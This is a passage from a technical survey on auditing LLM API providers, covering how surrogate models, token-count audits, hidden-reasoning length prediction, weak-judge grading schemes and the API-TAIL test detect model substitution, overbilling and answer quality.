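Mireshghallah and colleagues' explanation for their result suggests that detecting machine-generated text and telling models apart call for surrogates of different sizes. Small models gave high probabilities to text from almost any model of their own size or larger. Large models did so for a narrower range of text, and their scores rose sharply for their own text. The claimed model and its substitute will nearly always both have more than 125 million parameters, so a tiny surrogate may give similar probabilities to text from both. Large models' selectivity made them poor general detectors, but it could help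 a large surrogate tell the two models apart.

This is an inference, because the study measured only how well each model separated machine text from human text. Text from two models can be equally easy to tell from human text and still be easy to tell from each other. Wong and colleagues' results show that small models' scores do reflect some differences between the models that wrote the text. Average surprisal under GPT-Neo-2.7B separated GPT-3.5's text from human text with an AUC of 0.907, and GPT-4's text from the same human texts with an AUC of 0.769.

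GPT-3.5's text was more predictable to the surrogate than GPT-4's, which is awkward for an auditor. If a provider had sold GPT-4 and served GPT-3.5, the average surprisal would probably have fallen, making the cheaper model's text look more typical, as in the wrong-sign case from the colour example.

Binoculars, a better detector that scores text using two related surrogates, also showed less difference between the two models, with AUCs of 0.994 for GPT-3.5 and 0.981 for GPT-4. This fits the idea that improving detection can hurt identification, but the evidence is weak because AUCs close to 1 have little room to differ.

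To measure how much accuracy a smaller scorer loses in detecting a substituted model, researchers could replace a claimed model with a substitute and compare how well the small scorer and the full-size model detect the change. Neither Mireshghallah and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues ran this experiment, and Radvand and colleagues used their small surrogate only to separate human text from machine text.

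An auditor can measure the loss for a particular claimed model by running a pilot. The auditor collects responses to the same prompts from trusted endpoints for the claimed model and a few likely substitutes, then scores them all with several surrogates. The best surrogate is the one with the largest gap between models relative to the spread of its scores. The auditor should then measure its power on responses that weren't used to choose it. If no surrogate shows a clear gap for a plausible substitute, a pass gives no evidence against that substitute.

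### Bringing the surrogate closer to the claimed model

An auditor could also adapt the surrogate to be more like the claimed model. This is far cheaper than estimating the claimed model's probabilities directly, which would require asking a trusted endpoint for the next token many times at each position in a text. Radvand and colleagues found that 1,000 samples per position gave nearly the same accuracy as exact probabilities in most of their tests, but at that rate a 300-token response would need 300,000 requests.

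In *DALD*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a surrogate, training it to predict the target model's responses. They used 5,000 prompts and responses collected from the target, and LoRA to reduce the compute needed. They advise collecting responses from the exact version under test, because a surrogate that suits one version may not suit the next.

The fine-tuned surrogate detected GPT-4's answers to medical questions with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.82 for Fast-DetectGPT with its usual models. Gains were smaller where detection was already good, as with news text from Claude 3 Opus, where the AUC rose from 0.983 to 0.987. Some of the improvement may come from the base model rather than the fine-tuning, since the surrogate was built on Llama-2-7B and Fast-DetectGPT's usual models are older.

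Wong and colleagues got less encouraging results from the published fine-tuned model. Its average AUC across eight commercial models was 0.923, compared with 0.893 for standard Fast-DetectGPT, but the two were nearly equal for GPT-4 (0.899 and 0.900). When they used it for the Binoculars score, the average fell from 0.974 to 0.866, although the base models also differed in this comparison.

Their own method, kNNProxy, leaves the surrogate's weights alone and corrects its predictions with stored text from the target model:

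1. The auditor runs the target model's stored responses through the surrogate. For each position, the auditor saves the surrogate's internal representation of the preceding text, which is a list of numbers, along with the token that came next.
2. At each position in a suspect text, the auditor finds the stored contexts whose representations are nearest to the current one.
3. The auditor counts which tokens followed those contexts, giving closer matches more weight. This produces a second set of probabilities for the next token.
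4. The auditor mixes the two sets of probabilities:

corrected probability = λ × surrogate's probability + (1 − λ) × probability from stored text.

In the colour example, suppose the stored text reproduces the claimed model's probabilities exactly and λ is 0.5. The probabilities from the surrogate that gave a gap of zero change from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.55, 0.275, 0.175), and the gap becomes 0.2 × log(0.275/0.175), or about 0.09 nats. The gap now has the right sign, but it is less than half of the 0.22 nats that the claimed model gives.

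In practice, the stored text needs most of the weight. In Wong and colleagues' tests, the AUC rose from 0.810 with no stored text (λ = 1) to 0.905 when the stored text had 90 percent of the weight. Enlarging the store from 10,000 entries to 6 million also raised the AUC, from 0.879 to 0.943. At 400 tokens per response, collecting 6 million entries would take about 15,000 responses.

Capping the surprisal of each token is useful with any surrogate, because a few tokens that the surrogate predicts very badly can otherwise dominate the average. When Wong and colleagues capped surprisal at 7.5 nats, the AUC rose from 0.911 to 0.943. A cap of 5 nats removed too much information and gave an AUC of 0.916.

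With Binoculars as the underlying score, kNNProxy reached an average AUC of 0.990 for the eight commercial models. The stored text came from GPT-4 alone, yet detection also improved for every Claude and Gemini model. In another test, kNNProxy detected Claude 3 Sonnet better with a store of GPT-4 text (AUC 0.966) than with a store of Claude text (0.916), possibly because the stores differed in quality. The correction evidently captures much that many models share. This helps detect machine text, but an auditor checking whether one model has been substituted for another needs features specific to one model.

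### Comparing two candidates

An auditor who suspects a particular substitute can use two surrogates, one adapted to the claimed model and one to the substitute. For each token, the auditor takes the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, then averages over the text:

score = average of log[s_P(x) / s_Q(x)].

Here s_P is the surrogate for the claimed model and s_Q is the surrogate for the substitute. If both were exact copies of their models, the expected score would be KL(P‖Q), which is positive, when the claimed model wrote the text, and −KL(Q‖P), which is negative, when the substitute did. The expected score would therefore always have the correct sign.

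The ratio can also require far less text. In the colour example, it takes about 20 tokens to reach 90 percent power at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, compared with 79 when the claimed model is the only scorer. Both models produce "blue" equally often, so the word doesn't help the auditor distinguish them. It adds random variation to the average surprisal but contributes zero to the ratio.

The surrogates don't have to be very accurate. Suppose the auditor's two surrogates give (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Both underestimate how often their target model outputs "blue", but they share this error, so it cancels in the ratio. "Green" is still evidence for the claimed model and "red" is equally strong evidence for the substitute, so with a suitable threshold the test again needs about 20 tokens.

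Radvand and colleagues tested the version with exact copies on four open models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each model wrote 300-token continuations of news articles and Wikipedia passages, and the researchers attributed each text to the model under which it had the lowest average surprisal. The test wrongly attributed at most 2 percent of the other models' texts to any given model. It missed at most 4 percent of the texts by Llama 2, Falcon and Qwen, but it missed 14 percent of Llama 3's news texts and 10 percent of its Wikipedia texts.

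The researchers attribute these errors to the similarity of the two Llama models, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Practically all the misattributed news texts came from Llama 3, yet the test wrongly attributed about as many texts to Falcon as to Llama 2. The test also identified all of Llama 2's texts correctly, so the errors between the two Llama models went in only one direction.

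Differences in tokenization may have contributed. Llama 3 has a vocabulary about four times as large as Llama 2's, so it usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which tend to have higher surprisal. An auditor who compares models with different tokenizers should therefore use the total surprisal of the text, or the average per character, instead of the average per token.

Wong and colleagues ran the same kind of test with surrogates. They built a separate store of text for each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2 70B, then attributed each new text to the version of the surrogate that gave it the highest probability. They were right 84 percent of the time on average, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Accuracy was 94 percent for Llama 2 and 88 percent for PaLM 2, which leaves an average of about 77 percent for the other two. Most errors confused Claude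 with Llama 2 or PaLM 2.

This is the most direct evidence that an adapted surrogate can tell models apart, and the test was made harder by including paraphrased and altered texts. But all four models are from 2023 and from different companies, so the result doesn't show whether the method can distinguish a current model from a smaller model in the same family or from a quantized copy.

Binoculars also uses two surrogates, but it is designed to detect machine-generated text, and neither surrogate represents a candidate source. It divides the text's perplexity (the exponential of its average surprisal) under the first surrogate by a similar measure of how surprising the first surrogate's predictions are under the second. This corrects for topics that are hard to predict.

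This comparison only finds the nearest known model, so it can't show that a third model wrote the text. The auditor therefore still needs trusted responses from the claimed model to establish the normal range of scores.

### Using a near copy of the claimed model

The safest surrogate is one that is almost identical to the claimed model, such as a quantized copy. If the logarithms of its probabilities differ from the claimed model's by at most ε for every token, then

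|surrogate's gap − claimed model's gap| ≤ ε × Σ |q(x) − p(x)|.

In the colour example, the sum on the right is 0.4. A copy whose probabilities are all within about 10 percent of the original's has an ε of about 0.1, so its gap can differ from 0.22 by at most 0.04 nats and stays positive. A real quantized copy may have larger errors on rare tokens, which weakens this guarantee.

A related audit, which checks bills rather than which model answered, suggests that small mismatches need not cause problems. Many providers charge by the token, and the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model writes "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens, a dishonest provider could report "Morocco" as three tokens instead of one and charge for six, without changing the text the customer sees.

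Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test for this kind of overcharging. The auditor needs the model's next-token probabilities and repeats four steps:

1. The auditor sends a prompt and records the response along with the tokens that the provider reports.
2. The auditor uses the model to generate the same text several times, blocking any token that would change the text. From these samples, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write it.
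3. The auditor subtracts this estimate from the reported number to get the excess, E.
4. The auditor multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by 1 + λE and flags the provider if the score passes 20.

The weight λ must be small enough that the score never becomes negative. If the provider is honest, E averages zero, so the score behaves like the e-values used to monitor endpoints and has at most a 5 percent chance of ever passing 20. If λ is 0.07 and a provider adds exactly one token to every response, the score grows by 7 percent with each response and passes 20 after 45 responses. Real values of E vary, so the time to detection varies too.

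The researchers tested this on simulated providers serving Llama, Ministral and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They flagged dishonest providers within about 70 responses and raised no false alarms in 150 audits of an honest provider for each model.

They then had the simulated providers serve quantized copies while the auditor kept the original model. The test still worked, with results much like those for exact copies. Since the auditor had the more precise model, this experiment measured tolerance to a mismatch, not whether a model that needs less compute could do the scoring. It also concerned token counts, which quantization probably changes very little. A test that tolerates this mismatch can't detect that a provider has switched to a quantized copy.

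A near copy of a large model still needs far more memory than a small surrogate. An auditor with enough hardware to run the near copy may prefer to rent a little more and run the claimed model itself, as TokenRhythm's test does.

### Predicting the length of hidden reasoning

A small model can also help check a bill when the provider charges for hidden reasoning. In an example from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini used 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were hidden reasoning.

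Their system, PALACE, predicts the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the visible answer. They trained models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters on examples with known reasoning lengths, taken from DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama model trained to imitate it. They then refined the models with reinforcement learning, in which the reward for predicting ŷ tokens when the true number is y is

reward = max(0, 1 − |ŷ − y| / y).

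A prediction of 2,400 tokens scores 0.8 when the true number is 3,000. The researchers trained separate add-on weights for mathematics, coding, medicine and general questions, and a small classifier chooses which set to use for each prompt.

A prediction counted as correct if it was within 33 percent of the true number. The table shows the results for two versions of PALACE and for a simple network given only the lengths of the prompt and answer.

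| Questions | PALACE, Qwen2.5-1.5B | PALACE, Llama 3.2 1B | Lengths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.4% | 79.4% | 67.9% |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 43.5% | 27.1% |
| Coding | 58.4% | 34.3% | 45.0% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 43.4% | 45.0% |

The choice of base model mattered more than size. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters did no better overall than the one with 1.5 billion, and the smallest Llama model did worse than the simple network on coding and medicine.

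Single predictions are too inaccurate to support an accusation, but some of the errors cancel over many requests. The 1.5-billion-parameter version predicted the total length to within about 5 percent for general questions, 7 percent for mathematics and 17 percent for medicine. An auditor might therefore notice a provider that inflated its mathematics bills by 30 percent, but not one that inflated them by 5 percent. Collecting more requests wouldn't solve this, because the remaining error is a consistent bias in the predictions.

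PALACE also relies on the provider, the party under suspicion, to release genuine reasoning text for training. If the released examples are longer than the model's normal reasoning, the predictions will be too high and hide overcharging. The method also gives little protection against model substitution. A provider that served a cheaper model with shorter reasoning could report the number of tokens that the claimed model would normally have used, and the bill would match the prediction.

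## Grading answers with a weaker judge

An auditor may care more about whether an answer is right than about which model wrote it. Without an answer key, the auditor can have another model, called a judge, mark each answer right or wrong. The judge is often weaker than the model it marks, because the auditor has to be able to afford it. Its verdict is about correctness, which surprisal under a surrogate does not measure.

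Grades are a poor way to identify a model. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. On average, GPT-4o answered 69.0 percent correctly and Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, 68.4 percent. If a relay sold GPT-4o but served Llama, an auditor would have to grade about 51,000 answers to detect it with 90 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, even with perfect grading. On the college-level questions alone, where the scores were 87.1 and 82.6 percent, about 530 answers would be enough, which is still about twice the 250 one-word replies in an audit that counts short answers. A single wrong answer is almost no evidence of a substitute, since GPT-4o gets about three questions in ten wrong.

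### What makes an answer hard to judge

A judge can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors in GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or the first half of 2025. Each model attempted 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, then judged solutions by all 15 models without seeing the correct answers.

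The judges accepted more right answers on easier problems. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so on a hard problem a judge could reject a right answer because its own was wrong. Of the verdicts that rejected right answers on hard problems, 39.1 percent contained such a mistake. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the judges rejected.

The share of wrong answers a judge caught depended on which model had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17 percent of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice, while a strong model tends to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in seven models, where larger size and further training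 raised accuracy but made errors no easier to spot, and sometimes harder. An auditor with a weak judge will therefore find a smaller share of the claimed model's mistakes the better that model is.

A stronger judge doesn't always help. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability to solve problems, but on hard mathematics it levelled off at about 65 percent, where guessing gives 50. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B filter mathematics solutions, and measured how much removing the rejected solutions raised the share of correct ones. The difference between the two judges shrank on the easiest and hardest problems and when the solutions came from strong models. In those cases, neither judge raised the share by more than about 10 percentage points. An auditor who finds that a weaker judge does as well as a stronger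 one should therefore check whether either raises the share of correct solutions much.

### Newer judges

Judges have improved since then, but small ones still miss more mistakes than large ones. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models olympiad-level proofs that human experts had already graded. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. It ranged from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B, an open model that fits on one H100, to 87.7 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models' rate of accepting flawed proofs was 13.3 percentage points higher than the large models', but the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

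Judges often repeated a flawed step and approved it, or supplied a missing argument and passed the proof as complete. One of the researchers' prompts uses the second tendency by asking the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is substantial. They combined specialised prompts like this one with general ones in 12 calls per proof, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5 to 85.2 percent. The auditor has to make 12 calls instead of one, and the researchers needed graded proofs to find the prompts.

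Small judges still do much worse than large ones on tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. In *Blind Spots* (2026), judges tried to pick a successful attempt from a pool. Small judges achieved 22 to 47 percent of the improvement that perfect picking would give over random picking, while the larger GLM-5.2 achieved 52 to 74 percent.

Other judges are too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, write programs to check AI agents' work. The programs rejected 79 to 96 percent of the bad solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of the valid ones. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters could spot invented citations. They flagged nearly every citation, genuine or not, and the larger models did no better. But when GPT-5.4 judged chess commentary for *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), human experts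 agreed with 83 to 94 percent of its rejections and only 14 to 57 percent of its acceptances.

Since the errors vary so much, an auditor has to measure them on the task being graded. A cheap first step is to have the judge solve the task. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports a small experiment in which an expensive judge solved one programming task in only one of three tries and praised answers that contained the same bug. A cheaper judge solved it every time and was harder to fool. The test cost about 3 pence for the cheaper judge and 15 pence for the expensive one.

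The judge also shouldn't be the model that wrote the answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to medical image questions without knowing which model had written them. The odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. Showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer can also lead it to accept more wrong answers, as happened with the small model Qwen3-8B in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026). For simple factual questions, it may be safer to show a weak judge only the final answer.

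### What a verdict is worth

Suppose 90 percent of a provider's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90 percent of the right answers and rejects 60 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the auditor would get these results:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The judge roughly halves the error rate, from 10 percent to 4.7 percent, since 40 of the 850 accepted answers are wrong. But 90 of the 150 rejected answers, or 60 percent, are right. Right answers are so much more common than wrong ones that rejecting even a small share of them produces more false rejections than correct ones. If the judge rejected only 17 percent of wrong answers, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Qwen3-32B's solutions, 9.3 percent of the accepted answers would be wrong, barely less than the 10 percent without a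 judge.

An auditor who only wants to know the provider's overall accuracy can correct for the judge's errors:

accuracy = (share accepted − f) / (t − f).

Here t is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the example, the formula gives (0.85 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.9, the true share of right answers. The correction works only if the auditor measured t and f on answers like the provider's. Suppose the auditor measured them on a weaker model's answers, and the judge rejects only 17 percent of this provider's mistakes. The judge then accepts 893 answers, and the formula gives 98.6 percent instead of 90.

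Measuring those rates requires answers that someone has already graded reliably. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of reliable grades needed by more than half.

### Combining many weak judges

Several weak judges can do better than one if the auditor knows which of them to trust. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' method, Weaver, works this out with very few graded answers:

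1. Each judge scores every answer. The software converts the scores into votes to accept or reject, and drops the least reliable judges.
2. The auditor grades about 1 percent of the questions to estimate what share of the answers is right.
3. The software measures how often each pair of judges agrees and estimates from this how accurate each one is.
4. It combines the votes, giving accurate judges more weight, into a probability that each answer is right.

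The third step works because accurate judges agree with each other more often. Suppose judges A, B and C make independent errors, and each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Two judges with accuracies q₁ and q₂ agree when both are correct or both are mistaken:

agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂).

If A and B agree on 74 percent of answers, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent, their accuracies must be 90, 80 and 70 percent, assuming all three do better than guessing. Weaver solves a more general version of these equations, with separate accuracies for right and wrong answers.

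The accuracies then give the weights. If a judge with accuracy q accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by q/(1 − q), and if it rejects the answer, they are divided by the same factor. The factor is 9 for A, 4 for B and 2.3 for C. If A accepts an answer and the other two reject it, the combined factor is 9 / (4 × 2.3), or about 0.96. A simple majority would reject the answer, but the weighted vote is nearly a tie.

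Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 judges with up to 72 billion parameters to choose the best of 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave to each question. Some judges were ordinary chat models, and others were reward models, which are trained to score answers.

| Way of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Highest unweighted average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
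| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

The method also worked with smaller models. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and no judge was larger than about 8 billion parameters, Weaver reached 70.0 percent, compared with 57.2 percent for choosing the most common answer. But Weaver picks the best of 100 answers, while an auditor usually has to decide whether a customer's single answer is right.

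Running 33 judges takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained one small model, with about 400 million parameters, to predict Weaver's combined score. It kept 98.7 percent of Weaver's accuracy. For 100 answers to one question, it cut total computation by 97 percent, from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (billion billion operations), and nearly all of the remainder appears to come from writing the answers. The published reduction of 99.97 percent makes sense only for the judging itself. At 16 bits, the small model's weights take up 0.8 GB, so it runs easily on a consumer graphics card. But the researchers trained and tested it on questions from the same sets, so an auditor with a new kind of question would probably have to run all the judges first to produce training data.

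Weaver's main weakness is the assumption that judges make independent errors. Kohli had nine large models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and compared their labels with the majority of 100 human annotators. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, against 71.8 percent for the best single judge and about 94 percent for nine independent ones. Established weighting methods closed at most 11 percent of that gap, even when they could use the correct labels. *Agreement Overstates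 Evidence* (2026) puts ten open-weight judges at 3.5 independent votes, even when all ten agree.

Shared errors also distort Weaver's weights, because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. If A and B in the example made some of the same mistakes and agreed on 80 percent of answers instead of 74, the equations would put A at 95 percent and B at 84 percent. Weaver still did well in its own tests, probably because its judges differed in quality by up to 37.5 percentage points, so ignoring the bad ones helped a great deal. Its questions also had definite answers, while people often disagreed about Kohli's.

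### Accept, reject or refer

An auditor can also let the judge decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a more reliable check, such as a human expert. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, worked out when to do this. Their judge gives each answer a score w between 0 and 1. Assume for now that the judge is calibrated, meaning that 70 percent of the answers with a score of 0.7 are right, and so on for every score. Let the expensive check cost 1, accepting a wrong answer cost A, and rejecting a right one cost R. The expected costs are then:

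accept: A × (1 − w)

reject: R × w

refer: 1

The auditor minimizes expected loss by accepting answers that score above 1 − 1/A, rejecting those that score below 1/R and referring the rest. If A is 20 and R is 5, the thresholds are 0.95 and 0.2.

A calibrated judge can still be useless. If 90 percent of answers are right and the judge gives every answer a score of 0.9, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one answer from another. Every score falls between the thresholds, so the auditor runs the expensive check on all 1,000 answers. A sharper judge, whose scores are more often close to 0 or 1, might give 800 answers a score of 0.99 and the other 200 a score of 0.54. It is also calibrated, and its average score is still 0.9. The auditor now accepts 800 answers, of which eight are wrong, and checks the other 200. If each accepted error counts as much as 20 checks, the total loss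 is equivalent to 360 checks instead of 1,000.

The judge from the earlier example saves much less. Its accepted answers are right 95.3 percent of the time, just above the upper threshold. Its rejected answers are right 60 percent of the time, so the auditor should refer them. The 40 wrong answers it accepts cost 800 and the 150 checks cost 150, for a total of 950, only 5 percent less than checking everything.

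Real judges are often badly calibrated. The small models in *HALLMARK* typically gave a confidence of 0.95 while flagging almost everything. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed a version that assumes nothing about the judge and adjusts the thresholds as results come in. When the stronger check finds a wrong answer, the software raises the upper threshold if the answer scored above it and lowers the threshold slightly if not. A similar rule moves the lower threshold.

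The software also sends a small random sample of the clear cases to the expensive check. Without these spot checks, a judge could keep giving high scores to bad answers, because nobody would check the answers it accepted. If the auditor spot-checks 5 percent of accepted answers, the adjustment gives each result a weight of 20 to account for the unchecked ones.

The researchers proved that the share of wrong answers accepted stays below a chosen target plus a margin, which shrinks as wrong answers accumulate. With 5 percent spot checks and 95 percent confidence, the margin is still over 40 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers. A provider that is right 90 percent of the time has to give about 10,000 answers to produce that many. In the experiments, the error rates settled near their 15 percent target, so the guarantee seems very conservative. It also covers only the average over all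 questions, so a judge could accept a much larger share of wrong answers on one topic and still meet the guarantee.

The two-threshold method saved more checks when the judge's scores were more decisive. In one test, a model solved small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. It solved 44.2 percent of them when the stronger method checked every digit, which took 5.32 checks per puzzle, and 33.6 percent when it relied on the weaker judge alone. With the two-threshold method, it solved 43.1 percent using 2.87 checks per puzzle. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the judge's scores were less decisive, the two-threshold method reached 60 percent accuracy with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5 percent and 2.8 checks for the stronger method alone.

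### Proof of Quality

In a decentralised network, independent operators run models on their own hardware, and customers have no single company to trust. Some of these networks already use very small judges to decide how much to pay operators. For example, a scheme called Proof of Quality bases payment on scores from small evaluator models instead of requiring cryptographic proofs.

*Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested three evaluators on answers and news summaries from five small language models, using word overlap with a reference text as ground truth. One evaluator, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, had a correlation of 0.66 with the ground truth. The other two had correlations of −0.04 and −0.24, so paying operators by their scores would have been no better than chance with the first and worse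 than chance with the second.

The scheme barely penalised the bad evaluators for this, because it pays evaluators for speed and agreement with one another, not accuracy. In a simulation, the evaluator with the correlation of −0.24 earned 0.83 units per round, nearly as much as the best one's 0.86. The scores don't identify models either. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B both averaged slightly above 5.3 out of 10, so an operator could replace one with the other without losing much pay.

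Taking the median of the scores reduces the influence of a bad evaluator. In a follow-up with five evaluators, *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.748 for the median and 0.581 for the mean. But the median is reliable only when most evaluators are honest. When 80 percent of evaluators inflated their scores, payments to operators rose by 45 percent with the median and 39 percent with the mean.

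All of these evaluators compared the output with a reference answer, which a live network doesn't have. *PoQ-Judge* (Tian, Ding et al., 2026) therefore trained three judges that take only the question and the output as input. Training used 45,000 general examples, then 1,400 examples graded by GPT-4o-mini from the same tasks. The table compares these judges with earlier evaluators on 300 new outputs.

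| Evaluator | Parameters | Needs a reference answer | Correlation with ground truth | Time per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity (DistilRoBERTa) | 66 million | Yes | 0.647 | 0.8 ms |
| MiniLM, not trained for this task | 22 million | Yes | 0.331 | 0.5 ms |
| DeBERTa, not trained for this task | 184 million | Yes | −0.363 | 7.3 ms |
| TextCNN judge | 10 million | No | 0.472 | 1.0 ms |
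| MiniLM judge | 22 million | No | 0.676 | 13.3 ms |
| DeBERTa judge | 184 million | No | 0.747 | 14.8 ms |

Training mattered more than model type, since DeBERTa was the worst evaluator without training and the best with it. Even the slowest judge took less than 1 percent of the time the language models needed to write an output.

The DeBERTa judge's correlation was 0.830 for question answering but only 0.199 for summaries. Tian and colleagues mainly blame the ground truth, because a good summary can share few words with the reference. That is plausible, but if so, their data can't show whether the judge grades summaries well. An auditor would have to collect human ratings of some summaries to find out.

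## Running the claimed model on a small sample of responses

When a model's weights are public, an auditor can score responses with the claimed model itself instead of a surrogate. A check needs only a few hundred responses.

Even with exact probabilities, an honest provider's change of settings can alter the average surprisal as much as a substitute model does. An auditor who knows the settings can use a very sensitive test, but otherwise the test has to tolerate such changes and still detect a substitute.

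### Looking for responses that stand out

TokenRhythm's *API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, is a method for unknown settings that needs only the text of the responses. A change of temperature or system prompt makes the whole batch of responses more or less surprising to the claimed model. Partial substitution adds some very surprising responses and leaves the others alone. The method therefore corrects for the shift in the whole batch, then counts the responses that still stand out:

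1. The auditor sends the endpoint about 200 ordinary prompts, once each, and runs the responses through the claimed model.
2. For every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, the auditor gives each response a score, z, for how much more surprising it is than the claimed model's own text would be.
3. The auditor picks the temperature at which the scores add up to as close to zero as possible.
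4. At that temperature, the auditor counts the responses with a z above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count is above a threshold.

The score is the standardized excess surprisal. At each position, s is the surprisal of the token that the endpoint returned. H is the entropy of the claimed model's probabilities, which is the surprisal to expect on average, and σ² is the variance of the surprisal. With both sums taken over all the tokens in the response,

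z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²).

Suppose a response consists of 100 colour words. The claimed model's own words have an average surprisal of 0.898 nats and a standard deviation of 0.562, while the substitute's words average 1.118. Over 100 words, the substitute's excess is about 22 nats. Dividing this by √100 × 0.562, or 5.62, gives a typical z of about 3.9 for the substitute. The claimed model's own responses average a z of zero, and if their scores followed a normal distribution, only about one in 740 would be above 3.

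Real scores fit that distribution less well, especially when a provider changes something other than the temperature, so the researchers set the threshold by experiment. They ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings, including other temperatures, limits on which tokens can be sampled, a default system prompt, 8-bit and 4-bit weights, and penalties for repeating tokens. For each setting, they simulated 2,000 honest audits and found the count that at most 5 percent of the audits exceeded. They used the highest of these counts as the threshold. For 200 responses, it was between 5 and 8, depending on the model and the type of response.

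### Results on real endpoints

The researchers tested endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, an open Google model. They collected short responses of up to 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.5, and long ones of up to 400 tokens with each provider's default settings.

The researchers treated 26 endpoints as honest, based on the providers' documentation and a short probe. The false-alarm rate was at most 3.5 percent on the Qwen endpoints and 6.9 percent on the Gemma ones. The higher figure exceeds the 5 percent target because the calibration covers only the settings they thought to include. The low rates are slightly ambiguous, since an endpoint secretly using a hard-to-detect substitute would also have raised few flags.

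To measure power, the researchers mixed real responses from substitutes with responses they generated from the claimed model. The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests detected a substitute that answered 10 percent of them.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
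| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Power was at least 69 percent in 13 of the 16 cases. All three exceptions involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. This substitute is hard to detect partly because, on short Qwen responses, the auditor needs at least eight atypical responses to flag the endpoint. At 10 percent substitution, only about 20 of the 200 responses come from the substitute, so roughly a third of those 20 must be atypical. Doubling the audit to 400 requests raised the power against the copy from another provider to 62 percent on short responses and 93 percent on long ones.

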